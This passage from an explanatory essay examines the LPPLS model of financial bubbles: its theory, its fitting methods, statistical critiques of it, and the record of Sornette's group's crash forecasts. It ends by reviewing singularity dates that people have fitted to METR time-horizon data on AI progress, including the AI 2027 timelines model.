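The theory behind the curve comes from Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette (2000), in *Crashes as Critical Points*. A crash requires a great many people to sell at once, although most of them have never met and on an ordinary day roughly as many buy as sell. Johansen and colleagues explain the sudden agreement by imitation. Each trader in their model is in one of two states, +1 or −1 (buying or selling, say), and takes the sign of

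K × (sum of the neighbours' states) + σ × (private noise)

K measures how strongly traders imitate their contacts, and σ measures how strongly each trader follows their own signal. While K is small, groups of like-minded traders stay small. As K approaches a critical value K_c, the groups grow very large, and a small disturbance can move the whole market. The market's sensitivity to disturbances rises as a negative power of K_c − K and becomes infinite at K_c.

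To get from there to a date, Johansen and colleagues assume that K drifts smoothly and reaches K_c at t_c, although they say that they do not know what drives it. They also assume that the crash risk h, the probability per day of a crash if none has happened yet, rises in the same way as the sensitivity:

h(t) ≈ b·(t_c − t)^(−α)

where b is a positive constant. A simpler version of the model gives the same result by making dh/dt proportional to a power of h above 1. That is the growth equation with a positive ε, applied to risk instead of population, and α is 1/ε.

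### Why the price accelerates

Traders will hold a share that might crash only if its price rises fast enough to pay them for the risk. If a crash would wipe out a fraction κ of the price, the price must grow at a rate of κ·h for as long as no crash happens. (Johansen and colleagues ignore interest, dividends and dislike of risk.) A 1% daily risk of losing 25%, for example, requires growth of 0.25% a day. As the risk rises, so does the growth rate, and adding up the growth between t and t_c gives

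ln p(t) = ln p_c − (κb/m)·(t_c − t)^m, with m = 1 − α

Here p_c is the price at t_c if the bubble gets that far. The exponent m must lie between 0 and 1. If it were negative, the price would become infinite at t_c, and if it were above 1, the risk would fall instead of rising. With m in this range, the log price stays finite at t_c while its slope becomes infinite, whereas in the hyperbolic population model the population itself becomes infinite.

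The table gives an invented example with m = 1/3 and κ = 25%, in which the price would double over the last 100 days.

| Days before t_c | Price if no crash yet | Growth (% a day) | Crash risk (% a day) | Chance of no crash so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100% |
| 50 | 58 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 10 | 72 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 23% |
| 1 | 86 | 5.0 | 20 | 11% |
| 0 | 100 | infinite | infinite | 6% |

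In this example, a crash is more likely on the last day before t_c than on any other single day, but there is a 50% chance that one happens at least 42 days before t_c. Johansen and colleagues call a crash before t_c "not very likely", which seems wrong for a bubble of this size. Even a perfect estimate of t_c could therefore be a poor guide to the date of the crash.

The bubble also has a 6% chance of reaching t_c without a crash. The theory needs some such chance, because if a crash by t_c were certain, traders would all try to sell beforehand and the bubble could not last. The theory does not describe what happens after t_c. Knowing the date does not guarantee a profit either, since all the traders in the model know it and are already compensated for the risk through the price.

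### Oscillations that speed up

If every trader has the same number of neighbours, as on a square grid, the model produces the smooth curve above. Traders in real markets range in size from individuals to large pension funds, so Johansen and colleagues also consider a network with many levels. It starts with two linked traders. A diamond replaces the link, with the original pair at opposite corners and two new traders at the others. Each of the diamond's four links then becomes a diamond, and the process repeats. Most traders end up with two connections, and a few have very many.

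This network looks the same only when enlarged by certain fixed factors, a property called discrete scale invariance. A plain power of the time left, (t_c − t)^m, keeps its shape at every magnification. If the shape needs to repeat only when the time left changes by a fixed factor λ, the power can also carry a wave that repeats at each such step. The simplest is

cos[ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ], with ω = 2π/ln λ

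These waves are called "log-periodic" because they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left before t_c. On the calendar, they get shorter as t_c approaches. With λ = 2, ω is about 9.1, and a peak 80 days before t_c is followed by peaks 40, 20, 10 and 5 days before t_c.

Johansen and colleagues hoped the waves would help locate t_c, because they are easier to see in a price chart than a smooth acceleration. But when Brée and colleagues left the waves out, the estimates of t_c became only slightly less precise.

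The waves also do not require a hierarchy of traders. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) describes how the waves could arise from the interaction of two groups: investors who buy below an asset's estimated value and sell above it, and trend followers who push the price past that value in both directions. Finding such waves in a price is therefore weak evidence that traders imitate one another in a hierarchy.

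### The formula and its limits

Together, the acceleration and the waves make up the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model:

ln p(t) = A + (t_c − t)^m · {B + C·cos[ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ]}

| Parameter | Meaning | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| t_c | Most probable end of the bubble | Range of the search, such as the next 90 days |
| A | Log price at t_c | None |
| B | Size of the acceleration | Below 0 |
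| C | Size of the waves | Between −1 and 1 |
| m | Shape of the acceleration (the lower m is, the later the steep rise) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| ω | Frequency of the waves in the logarithm of the time left | 6 to 13 |
| φ | Position of the waves within their cycle | None |

The limits on ω mean that each wave lasts between 1.6 and 2.8 times as long as the next. Filimonov and Sornette explain that faster waves would follow random noise and slower ones would blend into the trend. According to Filimonov and colleagues, the values of ω for past bubbles roughly followed a bell curve, with an average of 6.35 and a standard deviation of 1.55. If so, the lower limit is strict enough to reject about 40% of those bubbles.

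The theory also requires that the expected price never fall before the crash, because a crash risk cannot be negative. The waves must therefore be small relative to the acceleration, with the ratio m·|B|/(ω·|C|) at about 1 or more. Many published curves nevertheless slope downwards part of the time, and critics argued that this rules out the proposed mechanism for those bubbles. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, found the point convincing but suggested that there may be several types of bubble. Filimonov and colleagues later lowered the limit to 0.8, arguing that real crashes take weeks. The lower limit admits curves that the original derivation excludes, so in practice the formula partly describes a price pattern and is not only a consequence of rational pricing.

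### From a price series to a range of dates

In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010), a set of public forecasts, the procedure was as follows:

1. Cut the series into many overlapping windows of 91 to 1,092 days, moving the start and end in steps of seven days. Nobody knows exactly when a bubble began, so no single window is the right one.
2. Fit the formula to the log prices in each window by least squares.
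3. Discard fits with parameters outside the limits.
4. Use the deviations between curve and price to create ten artificial series with similar errors, and fit those too. (Sornette and colleagues shuffle the deviations in blocks, for example of 25 days, so that errors on neighbouring days stay related.)
5. Collect the values of t_c from all the fits, and publish the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles and between the 5th and 95th.

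For the British FTSE 100 index, with data up to 10 November 2010, the narrower range was 27 November to 26 December and the wider one was 7 November to 3 January. The wider range starts before the last price because some fits put the end of the bubble before the data ended.

The least-squares step is difficult because a search over so many parameters easily gets stuck on a curve that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Filimonov and Sornette simplified it by splitting the wave into a cosine and a sine:

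C·cos[ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ] = C₁·cos[ω·ln(t_c − t)] + C₂·sin[ω·ln(t_c − t)]

where C₁ = C·cos φ and C₂ = C·sin φ. Once t_c, m and ω are fixed, the formula is linear in A, B, C₁ and C₂, and ordinary regression gives their best values at once. The computer has to search over only three parameters. In six-month windows of the Shanghai index between 1999 and 2011, Filimonov and Sornette never found more than three competing solutions. This is still a standard method, used for example in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), on the Iranian stock market.

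A better search does not make the fitted curve meaningful. Filimonov and Sornette themselves recall the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. The LPPLS formula has seven parameters, so the result depends heavily on the limits set on their values.

Later work often reports a confidence indicator too, which is the share of windows whose fits pass the filters. *On the Predictability of Stock Market Bubbles* (Demirer, Demos and colleagues, 2019) uses versions of it for several time scales. The indicator does not give a date for the end of the bubble. A value of 20% means that one window in five shows the pattern, not that there is a 20% chance of a crash.

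### How weakly prices determine t_c

The date t_c is the method's main output, but it is one of the parameters that the data determine least. Brée and colleagues measured this on the 834 days before the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. They took the best fit to the log prices and calculated how sharply the squared error rises as the seven parameters change in different combinations, or directions. The curvature in the steepest direction was over two billion times that in the flattest. Because the error rises with the square of the distance, the parameters could move about 47,000 times as far in the flattest direction for the same loss of fit. That direction was almost entirely a change in t_c, with a small shift in φ to compensate.

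The ratio is huge partly because it compares days with pure numbers. If t_c were measured in years of 250 trading days, the curvature along it would be 62,500 times as large. The choice of units does not affect the result of Brée and colleagues' test on artificial Hang Seng prices, where the typical error in t_c was about half the time left.

They also criticised the use of many windows to calculate a range. The fitted date varies from window to window because the data hardly determine it, but this variation may not match the true uncertainty. They suspected that published ranges were too narrow. The 2010 forecasts do not look too narrow against their own benchmark, a typical error of half the time left. The FTSE range of 27 November to 26 December is 29 days wide and centred about 32 days ahead, for which the benchmark would give a width of about 27 days. Most of the other ranges are wider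 relative to the time left. But the benchmark comes from artificial data that follow the formula exactly, which real prices are unlikely to do.

Sornette and colleagues replied that the problem is real but manageable if the search starts from many different parameter values. In their test, the true t_c was day 300 and the data stopped at day 240. Across 200 artificial series with normally distributed noise, the estimates averaged day 296 with a standard deviation of 20 days, a third of the 60 days between the end of the data and t_c. Noise with more extreme values gave almost the same result.

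The smaller error is probably due largely to the kind of noise. Each day's error in this test was apparently independent of the last, so errors largely cancelled out, but in Brée and colleagues' test they were very persistent. Sornette and colleagues agree that persistent errors describe real bubbles reasonably well, so Brée and colleagues' test is more realistic, though less favourable to the method.

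Demos, Zhang and Sornette (2015) later confirmed the main finding in *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles*. They applied the same curvature analysis to four historical bubbles and many artificial ones, and found "overwhelming evidence" that the data determine the beginning of a bubble much better than its end. They also found that the data determine the exponent m and the frequency ω well, and took this as support for the model.

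Lin and Sornette tried to avoid much of the fitting problem in *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009). They let the critical time vary randomly, calculate a critical time from each price, and diagnose a bubble if these times keep returning to a stable value that is not too far ahead.

### An interval in place of a date

Filimonov and colleagues kept the formula but changed what the analyst reports. They start from the ordinary profile likelihood, which for this model is

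L(t_c) ∝ F(t_c)^(−n/2)

Here F(t_c) is the smallest sum of squared errors for a given t_c, and n is the number of prices. Their modified version multiplies this by a correction for the uncertainty in the other parameters. Roughly speaking, the correction lowers the likelihood of a date that fits well only with finely tuned values of m, ω and the other parameters, relative to one that fits well over a broad range of values. The interval contains every date whose modified likelihood exceeds 5% of the maximum.

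For the Shanghai index on 12 June 2015, the correction moved the most likely end date in a 180-day window almost three weeks earlier, from 8 July to 18 June, without any new data. Under the ordinary profile likelihood, 18 June had a likelihood of 0.64 relative to 8 July. Under the modified version, 8 July had a likelihood of 0.91 relative to 18 June. The usual filter would have rejected 18 June because its ω of 5.85 is just below 6, but Filimonov and colleagues kept it because the uncertainty in ω allowed values from about 5.5 to 6.1.

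Showing both scenarios is clearly better than giving a single date. But the correction changes the ranking of the dates more than the width of the interval. Filimonov and colleagues report that the ordinary and modified 5% intervals agree rather well in this case and many others.

Both versions also assume that errors on different days are independent. If errors in the Shanghai index were as persistent as those in the artificial Hang Seng series, the roughly 120 prices in a 180-day window would contain about as much information on the slow trend as four independent prices. The true interval would be much wider than the reported one.

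The choice of window is another source of uncertainty that a single interval leaves out. On 12 June 2015, different windows gave very different answers:

| Length of window | Estimated end of the Shanghai bubble |
|---|---|
| Up to 160 days | About now |
| 180 to 350 days | In 20–30 or 60–90 days |
| Over 350 days | No stable estimate |

On artificial prices that followed the formula with little noise, estimates from different windows came to agree. Those from long windows clustered around the true date about 130 days before it, and those from shorter windows did so 40 to 70 days before it. Filimonov and colleagues attribute the disagreement on real prices to "model error", meaning that the formula only approximates whatever drives those prices.

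The estimate becomes very precise only after the bubble has ended. In the artificial test, once the price had turned down, windows of every length gave almost exactly the right date. Filimonov and colleagues found the same with real prices. The method could reliably identify the turn within a few days after it happened, even when the forecast had been inconclusive.

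## How good is the record of bubble forecasts made this way?

The full record of Didier Sornette's group does not show that its method dates the end of bubbles better than chance, although the group has made some striking forecasts, most notably of the fall in Chinese shares in August 2009. Fits to past crashes are the weakest evidence because the analyst already knows the date. Forecasts announced in advance are better evidence if the failures are as easy to find as the successes. The best evidence should come from the sealed forecasts the group published between 2009 and 2011, because nobody could alter or quietly drop them.

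### Fits to past crashes

Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, mark eight peaks on a chart of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2000. The index accelerated before each peak in the way the LPPLS formula describes, then fell by more than 15% in less than three weeks. Because the chart works backwards from crashes, it cannot show how often the same curve appears without a crash following. Not all crashes fit the formula, either. Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, cites a later test in which only seven of 11 Hang Seng crashes had parameters within the usual limits.

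A fairer test searches every period, whether or not a crash followed. *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (Chang and Feigenbaum, 2004) describes a test in which two other researchers fitted the formula to every stretch of 750 trading days in the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. When the fitted parameters matched a chosen profile, the chance of a crash within a year was 54.1%. Chang and Feigenbaum regard such searches as perhaps the most convincing evidence for the pattern. But the figure means little without the corresponding chance for all the other stretches. Neighbouring stretches also share almost all their data, so a few crashes can produce many hits. A one-year window is also wide for a method that is supposed to predict the dates of crashes.

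### Forecasts announced in advance

The table lists the best-known public forecasts from before the sealed ones.

| Market and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese shares, 1999 | Recovery by the end of the year | Shares recovered |
| US shares, 2002 | Severe fall from early 2003 until the first half of 2004 | The S&P 500 gained 26% in 2003 |
| US housing, 2005 | Turning point around mid-2006 | Prices peaked around mid-2006 |
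| Chinese shares, October 2007 | Warning at a conference, with no published window | Shanghai index peaked that month and lost about 70% in a year |
| Oil, June 2008 | Bubble, with a window calculated later | Price peaked on 3 July and fell steeply from 11 July |
| Chinese shares, 10 July 2009 | End between 17 and 27 July (60% probability) or 10 July and 10 August (80%) | First sharp fall on 29 July, peak on 4 August |

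The 2009 forecast is the best of these. The group posted it online before the event, with probabilities, and the Shanghai index fell by 22% in August, the largest fall among 89 stock indices worldwide. Falls of that size are rare, so this success is hard to explain by luck alone. A writer at MIT Technology Review who had publicly doubted the forecast admitted being wrong.

Even so, the narrower window ended two days before the first sharp fall and eight days before the peak. Yan and colleagues also describe an unpublished update with five more days of data, which gave an 80% window of 19 July to 3 August. That window contains the first fall but ends one day before the peak, so the update was right only if the bubble ended with the first fall.

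The other successes are less well documented. For oil, Yan and colleagues give an 80% interval of 17 May to 14 July 2008, which contains the peak. They used only prices up to 23 May, six days after the interval opens, but they calculated the interval after the crash. For Chinese shares in 2007, they mention only a public announcement at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm. The housing forecast named the right time about a year ahead, which few others did, but "around mid-2006" is too vague to score precisely.

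The clearest miss is the forecast for US shares. In 2002, Sornette and his colleague Wei-Xing Zhou expected a rally to end by the first quarter of 2003 and a long decline to follow. Instead, a rally began in March 2003 and lasted for years. Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* discusses this forecast alongside the correct one for Japan. Both forecasts used a version of the formula for falling markets, in which the waves get longer after a peak instead of shorter before one, so they test the same idea of herding but not the method's ability to date the end of a bubble.

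These cases cannot give a success rate, because nobody kept a list of every forecast as it was made. Success is also loosely defined. Yan and colleagues say preliminary research suggests that about a third of bubbles end in a soft landing, so a forecast can be right even if the price only stops rising.

### Sealed forecasts

The group ran the Financial Bubble Experiment to answer the charge of cherry-picking. Woodard and colleagues wrote their forecasts in a document and at first published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that a program computes from the file. About six months later they released the document. If they had changed a single character, the fingerprint would no longer have matched. They promised to reveal every forecast, good or bad, and the delay kept traders from acting on the dates.

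The experiment tested whether the group could recognise bubbles before they ended, and whether it could predict, better than chance, the range of dates in which they would end. The group sealed its forecasts but did not fix the rules for judging them in advance. Woodard and colleagues wrote that they would have liked to define success precisely, but left this for later. Once the results were in, they looked at the largest fall in price, the share of days on which the price rose, and the smoothed growth rate. They later added an index of how well the formula fitted. With several measures and no fixed thresholds, an analyst can nearly always find one that changed at about the right time.

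The first set, Volume I, covered four assets. The group sealed three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and the fourth, for cotton, on 23 December.

| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Ibovespa share index | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct–17 Dec 2009 | Growth stopped within the window; an 11% fall came about two weeks after it | Supports the date |
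| Index of euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009–9 Feb 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year in August–September 2009 | Turned just before the forecast |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009–7 Sept 2010 | Fell 13% in 68 days, then levelled off | Supports the date |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | 5 Dec 2009–9 Apr 2010 | Fell 12% in 32 days, then rebounded | Undecided |

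Woodard and colleagues are fairly candid about their forecasts for the bond index and cotton. The largest fall in the bond index after the forecast was 0.7%, and they say that their newer index would have ruled that forecast out. They call cotton a partial success or failure, and suggest that they had found a "baby" bubble inside a larger one. Their university, ETH Zurich, was less careful in its press release, which reported a clear regime change in all four assets. Sornette said that the textbooks would have to be rewritten if the group could prove it was right. Silvio Borner, an economist at Basel University, told Swissinfo that the claim was daring and that anyone who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything.

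Whether the gold forecast looks successful depends on when it is judged. The group presented its results on 3 May 2010, when gold was below its December 2009 peak of a little over $1,200 an ounce. Gold passed that peak about a week later and reached about $1,900 in September 2011. Two years after the forecast, it cost about $1,700, compared with about $1,060 when the group sealed the document. The forecast correctly anticipated a correction, but the correction lasted only a little over two months, and the price then rose for another year and a half. An investor who sold gold in late 2009, expecting the bubble to end, would have missed most of this rise.

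Volume II, with data up to 12 May 2010, lists gold in Swiss francs as a current bubble, nine days after the group had presented gold as a bubble that had ended. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a change of currency can alter the shape of a price curve. Together, though, they make the first hypothesis very hard to refute, since the group could take a fall in price as the end of the bubble and a continued rise as its growth.

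Woodard and colleagues named seven bubbles in Volume II. Gold, cotton and oil had no dates. The other four did:

| Asset | 60% window (2010) | 90% window (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium | 5 June–5 July | 16 May–22 July |
| Platinum | 2 June–4 August | 23 May–16 September |
| Nasdaq share index | 5 July–12 August | 28 May–19 August |
| Index of US property shares | 18 May–16 July | 13 May–22 August |

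The main Volume II document gives the windows but no scores. The Nasdaq forecast looks like a miss. The index peaked on 23 April, before the forecast, and had fallen 17% by 2 July. It then rose over the 60% window, in which the bubble was forecast as most likely to end.

### Twenty-five windows and one correction

Volume III is much larger. Woodard and colleagues identified 27 bubbles from data up to 10 November 2010 and gave date windows for 25 of them. On 2 May 2011 they published what they called "somewhat subjective" scores of 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst). Of the 27 assets, 24 scored 1 for the existence of a bubble and three scored 0. Fifteen scored 1 for the dates, five scored 0 and three scored −1, while copper and sugar have no date score.

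The fifteen good scores and three bad ones are weaker support for the method than they appear. The 90% windows alone should have caught about 21 of the 23 scored assets, so even on the group's own scoring the windows may have been too narrow. More importantly, the scores are far from independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets, including corn, silver, the Australian dollar and share indices from London to Hong Kong, had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of data.

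Most of the windows would have caught a shared fall at almost any time in the following month, since every day from 10 November to 10 December lies within at least 18 of the 25 wider windows. Volume III therefore comes close to being a single forecast that markets would soon fall together. That forecast was right, but it counts as one success rather than 15. The rise in the number of bubbles from seven to 27 just before the fall is a point in the method's favour.

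Only four assets clearly avoided the shared correction. Of their predicted dates, one was rated good, one neutral and two bad. The good one was for F5 Networks, a technology company whose shares fell by about a fifth in a single day in January 2011, within the predicted window, after a disappointing revenue forecast. The bad ones were for Starbucks and the equipment company United Rentals. Four cases are too few to support a conclusion either way.

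A good score also did not mean that the price had peaked. The 60% window for cotton was 12 to 13 November, and the price fell sharply that week. But it then recovered, and in February 2011 it passed $2 a pound, about a third above its November high. The cotton forecast still scored 1 in May. The window for silver was 13 to 18 November. Its price in Swiss francs had risen by more than half by the end of April, yet the forecast scored 0 rather than −1.

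### What luck would produce

A simple calculation shows how much the missing definition of success matters. The wider windows in Volume III covered an average of 44 days after the last day of data, or about 31 trading days. The table gives the chance that a price moving at random, with no trend and no bubble, will fall by at least 5% or 10% from a peak at some point in 31 trading days.

| Fall that counts as success | Typical daily move of 1% | Typical daily move of 1.5% |
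|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 79% |
| 10% | 7% | 28% |

A daily move of 1% is normal for a fairly calm share index, and 1.5% for many single shares and commodities. With moves of this size, if a 5% fall counts as a success, luck alone would produce between 12 and 18 successes among the 23 scored assets, so the actual total of 15 is unremarkable. If only a 10% fall counts, luck would produce between two and six. Fifteen would then be extraordinary if the assets had moved independently, but they did not.

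The same calculation applies to Volume I. A 12% fall in cotton is weak evidence if, as Woodard and colleagues acknowledge, it was similar to other falls in the previous year. The 90% window for gold was almost 11 months long, and a volatile price will very often fall by 10% at some point in that time. A better experiment would have fixed the size of the fall beforehand and compared the chosen assets with randomly picked ones over the same dates. The comparison would also have accounted for the shared correction, because the randomly picked assets would have fallen too.

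### Statistical tests

Chang and Feigenbaum tested the theory of Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette on the most famous case, the S&P 500 before the crash of 19 October 1987. They used daily price changes rather than prices, because a flexible curve can closely fit randomly wandering prices by chance. If the theory is right, its pattern must also appear in the daily changes.

They compared the theory with a simple rival in which prices grow at a constant average rate, plus random noise. The result is a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the theory divided by their probability under the rival, so values above 1 favour the theory. The table uses data from January 1983 to 16 October 1987, with time counted in trading days.

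| Evidence | Wide range of parameter values | Values close to the usual curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| Daily price changes | 0.75 | 0.014 |
| Daily price changes and the date of the crash | 1.96 | 0.13 |

The theory does worst in the right-hand column, where Chang and Feigenbaum assumed parameters like those its supporters obtain by fitting prices. It beats the rival model only when the crash date counts as evidence and the parameters can vary widely. That small advantage comes from a period that researchers study because it ended in a crash. The rival model was also easy to beat on the crash date, because it gave a crash the same 1 in 9,190 chance on every trading day.

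The data contained almost no information about the waves. Chang and Feigenbaum began with an average frequency ω of 6.4, based on earlier studies, and almost five years of prices barely changed the average or the uncertainty. The data were only slightly more informative about the critical time t_c. Its most probable value was in the week of 9 November 1987, whereas the usual curve fit gave 20 October, one day after the crash. For most other dates, the data barely changed the probability. Chang and Feigenbaum stress that their result is evidence against this particular theory, and that the price pattern could still be a warning sign for some other reason.

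Grobys examined a check that many LPPLS studies rely on. After fitting the curve, researchers test whether the gaps between curve and price keep returning to zero, as they should if the curve has captured the trend. If they do, the researchers report an LPPLS "signature". Grobys applied this check to artificial prices, which he made by stringing together randomly drawn daily or monthly price changes of the S&P 500. Drawing the changes at random destroys any acceleration or wave, so these prices could not contain the pattern. He made 1,000 series from monthly data for 1871 to 2022 and 1,000 from daily data for 1980 to 1986.

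At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the check found a signature in 84.8% of the artificial monthly series and 82.8% of the daily ones. The standard thresholds are meant for raw data, whereas this check is applied to the gaps between the data and a fitted curve. With seven adjustable parameters, the curve follows even a random series so closely that the gaps usually pass. When the thresholds were recalculated from the artificial series, the signatures in the real S&P 500 were no longer significant (p = 0.60 for the monthly data and 0.81 for the daily data). Gold futures from 2015 to 2024 gave a borderline result (p = 0.058).

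Grobys tested a single check on one window at a time, so a false-positive rate of 85% does not mean that 85% of bubble forecasts are false alarms. Sornette's group also discards fits with parameters outside the limits and compares many windows. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues combined the check with such limits and found a false-positive rate of 0.2%, but its artificial prices came from a standard model of changing volatility, which Grobys considers too unlike real markets. Published studies that rely mainly on the check Grobys tested need to be re-examined.

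His daily fit also shows how uninformative the predicted date can be. With data up to the end of 1986, the formula put t_c about 109 trading days ahead, in early June 1987, but the crash came after 202 trading days. The typical date from the artificial series, 188 trading days ahead, happened to be closer, even though those series contained no information about the crash.

The group's own statistical test gave a more favourable result, but it covered rebounds from market lows rather than crashes. Yan and colleagues fitted the formula to 11,662 windows of the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2009, looking for accelerating falls. They defined a rebound as a day with the lowest price within 200 days on either side. They used the data before 1975 to learn which fitted parameters tended to come before rebounds, then used those parameters to raise alarms in the later data. Each alarm lasted 40 days after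 the signal.

Yan and colleagues showed the outcome in an error diagram, which plots the share of rebounds missed against the share of time under alarm. Random alarms that cover 20% of the time miss 80% of the rebounds on average. Their alarms did clearly better, since the share of missed rebounds dropped quickly as the time under alarm increased from zero. They describe this as very significant predictive ability, but give the results only as curves, without a margin of error. Their strict definition of a rebound also left few to predict. The test's great advantage over the Financial Bubble Experiment is that it defines a success exactly and penalises false alarms. A similar test on crashes, with rules fixed in advance, would be much better evidence than another list of successful forecasts.

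### AI shares

In *Magnificent 7*, Grobys applied the LPPLS formula to the share prices of seven large American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) up to 17 January 2025. He found strong evidence of bubbles in four of them and warned of a risk to the whole financial system if several ended at once.

Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, did later fall 36% during the market turmoil over US tariffs, according to The Motley Fool's *Are Nvidia shares going to crash?* (2025). Tariffs would probably have hurt share prices even without a bubble, though a supporter of the method could count the fall as a success, because in Sornette's theory almost any shock can bring down a market that has become unstable. The fall was temporary. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) puts Nvidia's market value at $4.49 trillion in March 2026, about a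 third more than on the last day of Grobys's data. As with gold in 2009, the warning came before a correction but was a poor guide to prices over the next year or two.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) used a different method, applying a standard test for explosive price growth to the Nasdaq index from 1975 to December 2025. It found only one episode, from November 1999 to March 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, and none in recent years. The two results are compatible, since the prices of four shares can accelerate while a broad index does not.

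By late 2026, more observers believed there was an AI bubble. The economist Owen Lamont, who had said "not yet" in January, put the chance at 70% in November (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, described a study of 170 years of articles in *The Economist* that gave a probability of 97% for September. Both figures are probabilities that a bubble exists, not forecasts of when it will end.

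## What singularity dates have been fitted to AI progress?

Fits to AI progress have produced singularity dates from November 2025 to July 2034. The first few have already passed. The later ones depend either on a percentage chosen largely by judgement or on a data series that does not measure what AI can do. Most fits use METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike a test score, which stops at 100%, a time horizon has no upper limit.

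### A hyperbola through METR's data

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Soon afterwards, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted METR's figures with a hyperbola:

H = C/(t* − t)^P

Here H is the time horizon and P is the power, which equals 1/ε. The contributor tried several powers and got a different date for each.

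| Power P | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The date for P = 3 is two days after von Foerster's doomsday. Even with P = 1, the hyperbola's squared error was only a third of an exponential's. This looked like good evidence that a singularity was near.

Another user, gjm, read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the time horizon, but fitted the exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. It then compared both curves by their errors in the time horizon. Either fitting method is legitimate alone, but fitting to logarithms gives much less weight to errors in the largest values. The exponential therefore had large errors on the newest models, where errors counted most in the comparison.

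When gjm fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, the exponential's total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, compared with 0.209 for the hyperbola with P = 2. The exponential also fitted better when both were fitted to logarithms. The contributor agreed and corrected the post.

The hyperbolic fits had supported the same conclusion even before the correction. Their errors kept shrinking as the power P rose to 40. Each extra unit of P moves the date about 195 days later, so P = 40 would put the singularity in about 2046. With a power that high and a date that distant, a hyperbola is almost an exponential over the years with data. The contributor had ruled out powers above 3 on other grounds, including that exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The singularity looked imminent much more because of that limit than because of the data.

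The corrected exponential doubles every 137 days and would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours on 20 November 2026. But gjm warned against extrapolating far, because a double exponential and a curve that levels off fitted about equally well.

### A fixed cut in every doubling time

The best-known singularity in a forecast of AI progress comes from the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does all the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They started from METR's stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This was 15 minutes in March 2025, and they assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months.

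Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Most of the remaining probability went to exponential growth. If s is the share by which each doubling shortens, this is a hyperbola with 2^(−ε) = 1 − s. For a first doubling of length d₀, the wait until the blowup is therefore

d₀/(1 − 2^(−ε)) = d₀/s

A 10% cut corresponds to ε = 0.15, or a power of 6.6. The dates in the table assume that the first doubling starts in mid-March 2025 and takes 4.5 months.

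| Each doubling takes | ε | Months until the blowup | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% less time | 0.07 | 90 | September 2032 |
| 8% less | 0.12 | 56 | November 2029 |
| 10% less | 0.15 | 45 | December 2028 |
| 20% less | 0.32 | 22.5 | End of January 2027 |

The singularity date depends only on the present doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, not on the present time horizon. Halving the percentage doubles the time until the singularity. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a range of 2.5 to 9 months for the present doubling time, which puts the singularity 25 to 90 months away if the percentage is 10%. They gave no range for the percentage.

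Their simulations never reach infinity, because they stop once the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The approaching blowup still affects the result, since it makes the choice of threshold matter much less. Jurkovic thought a horizon of about 1.5 working months would be enough, while Lifland's central estimate was ten years, 80 times as long. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the second threshold comes more than two years after the first. With the 10% rule it comes less than eight months later, in about April 2028 instead of August 2027. (Both calculations leave out the speed-up from AI-assisted research and the other adjustments in the full model.)

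### The dispute over the 10% rule

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model in June 2025. One objection was that the blowup date does not depend on the present time horizon. Someone else had tested this by running the code with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Under the plain 10% rule, a system that started at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity.

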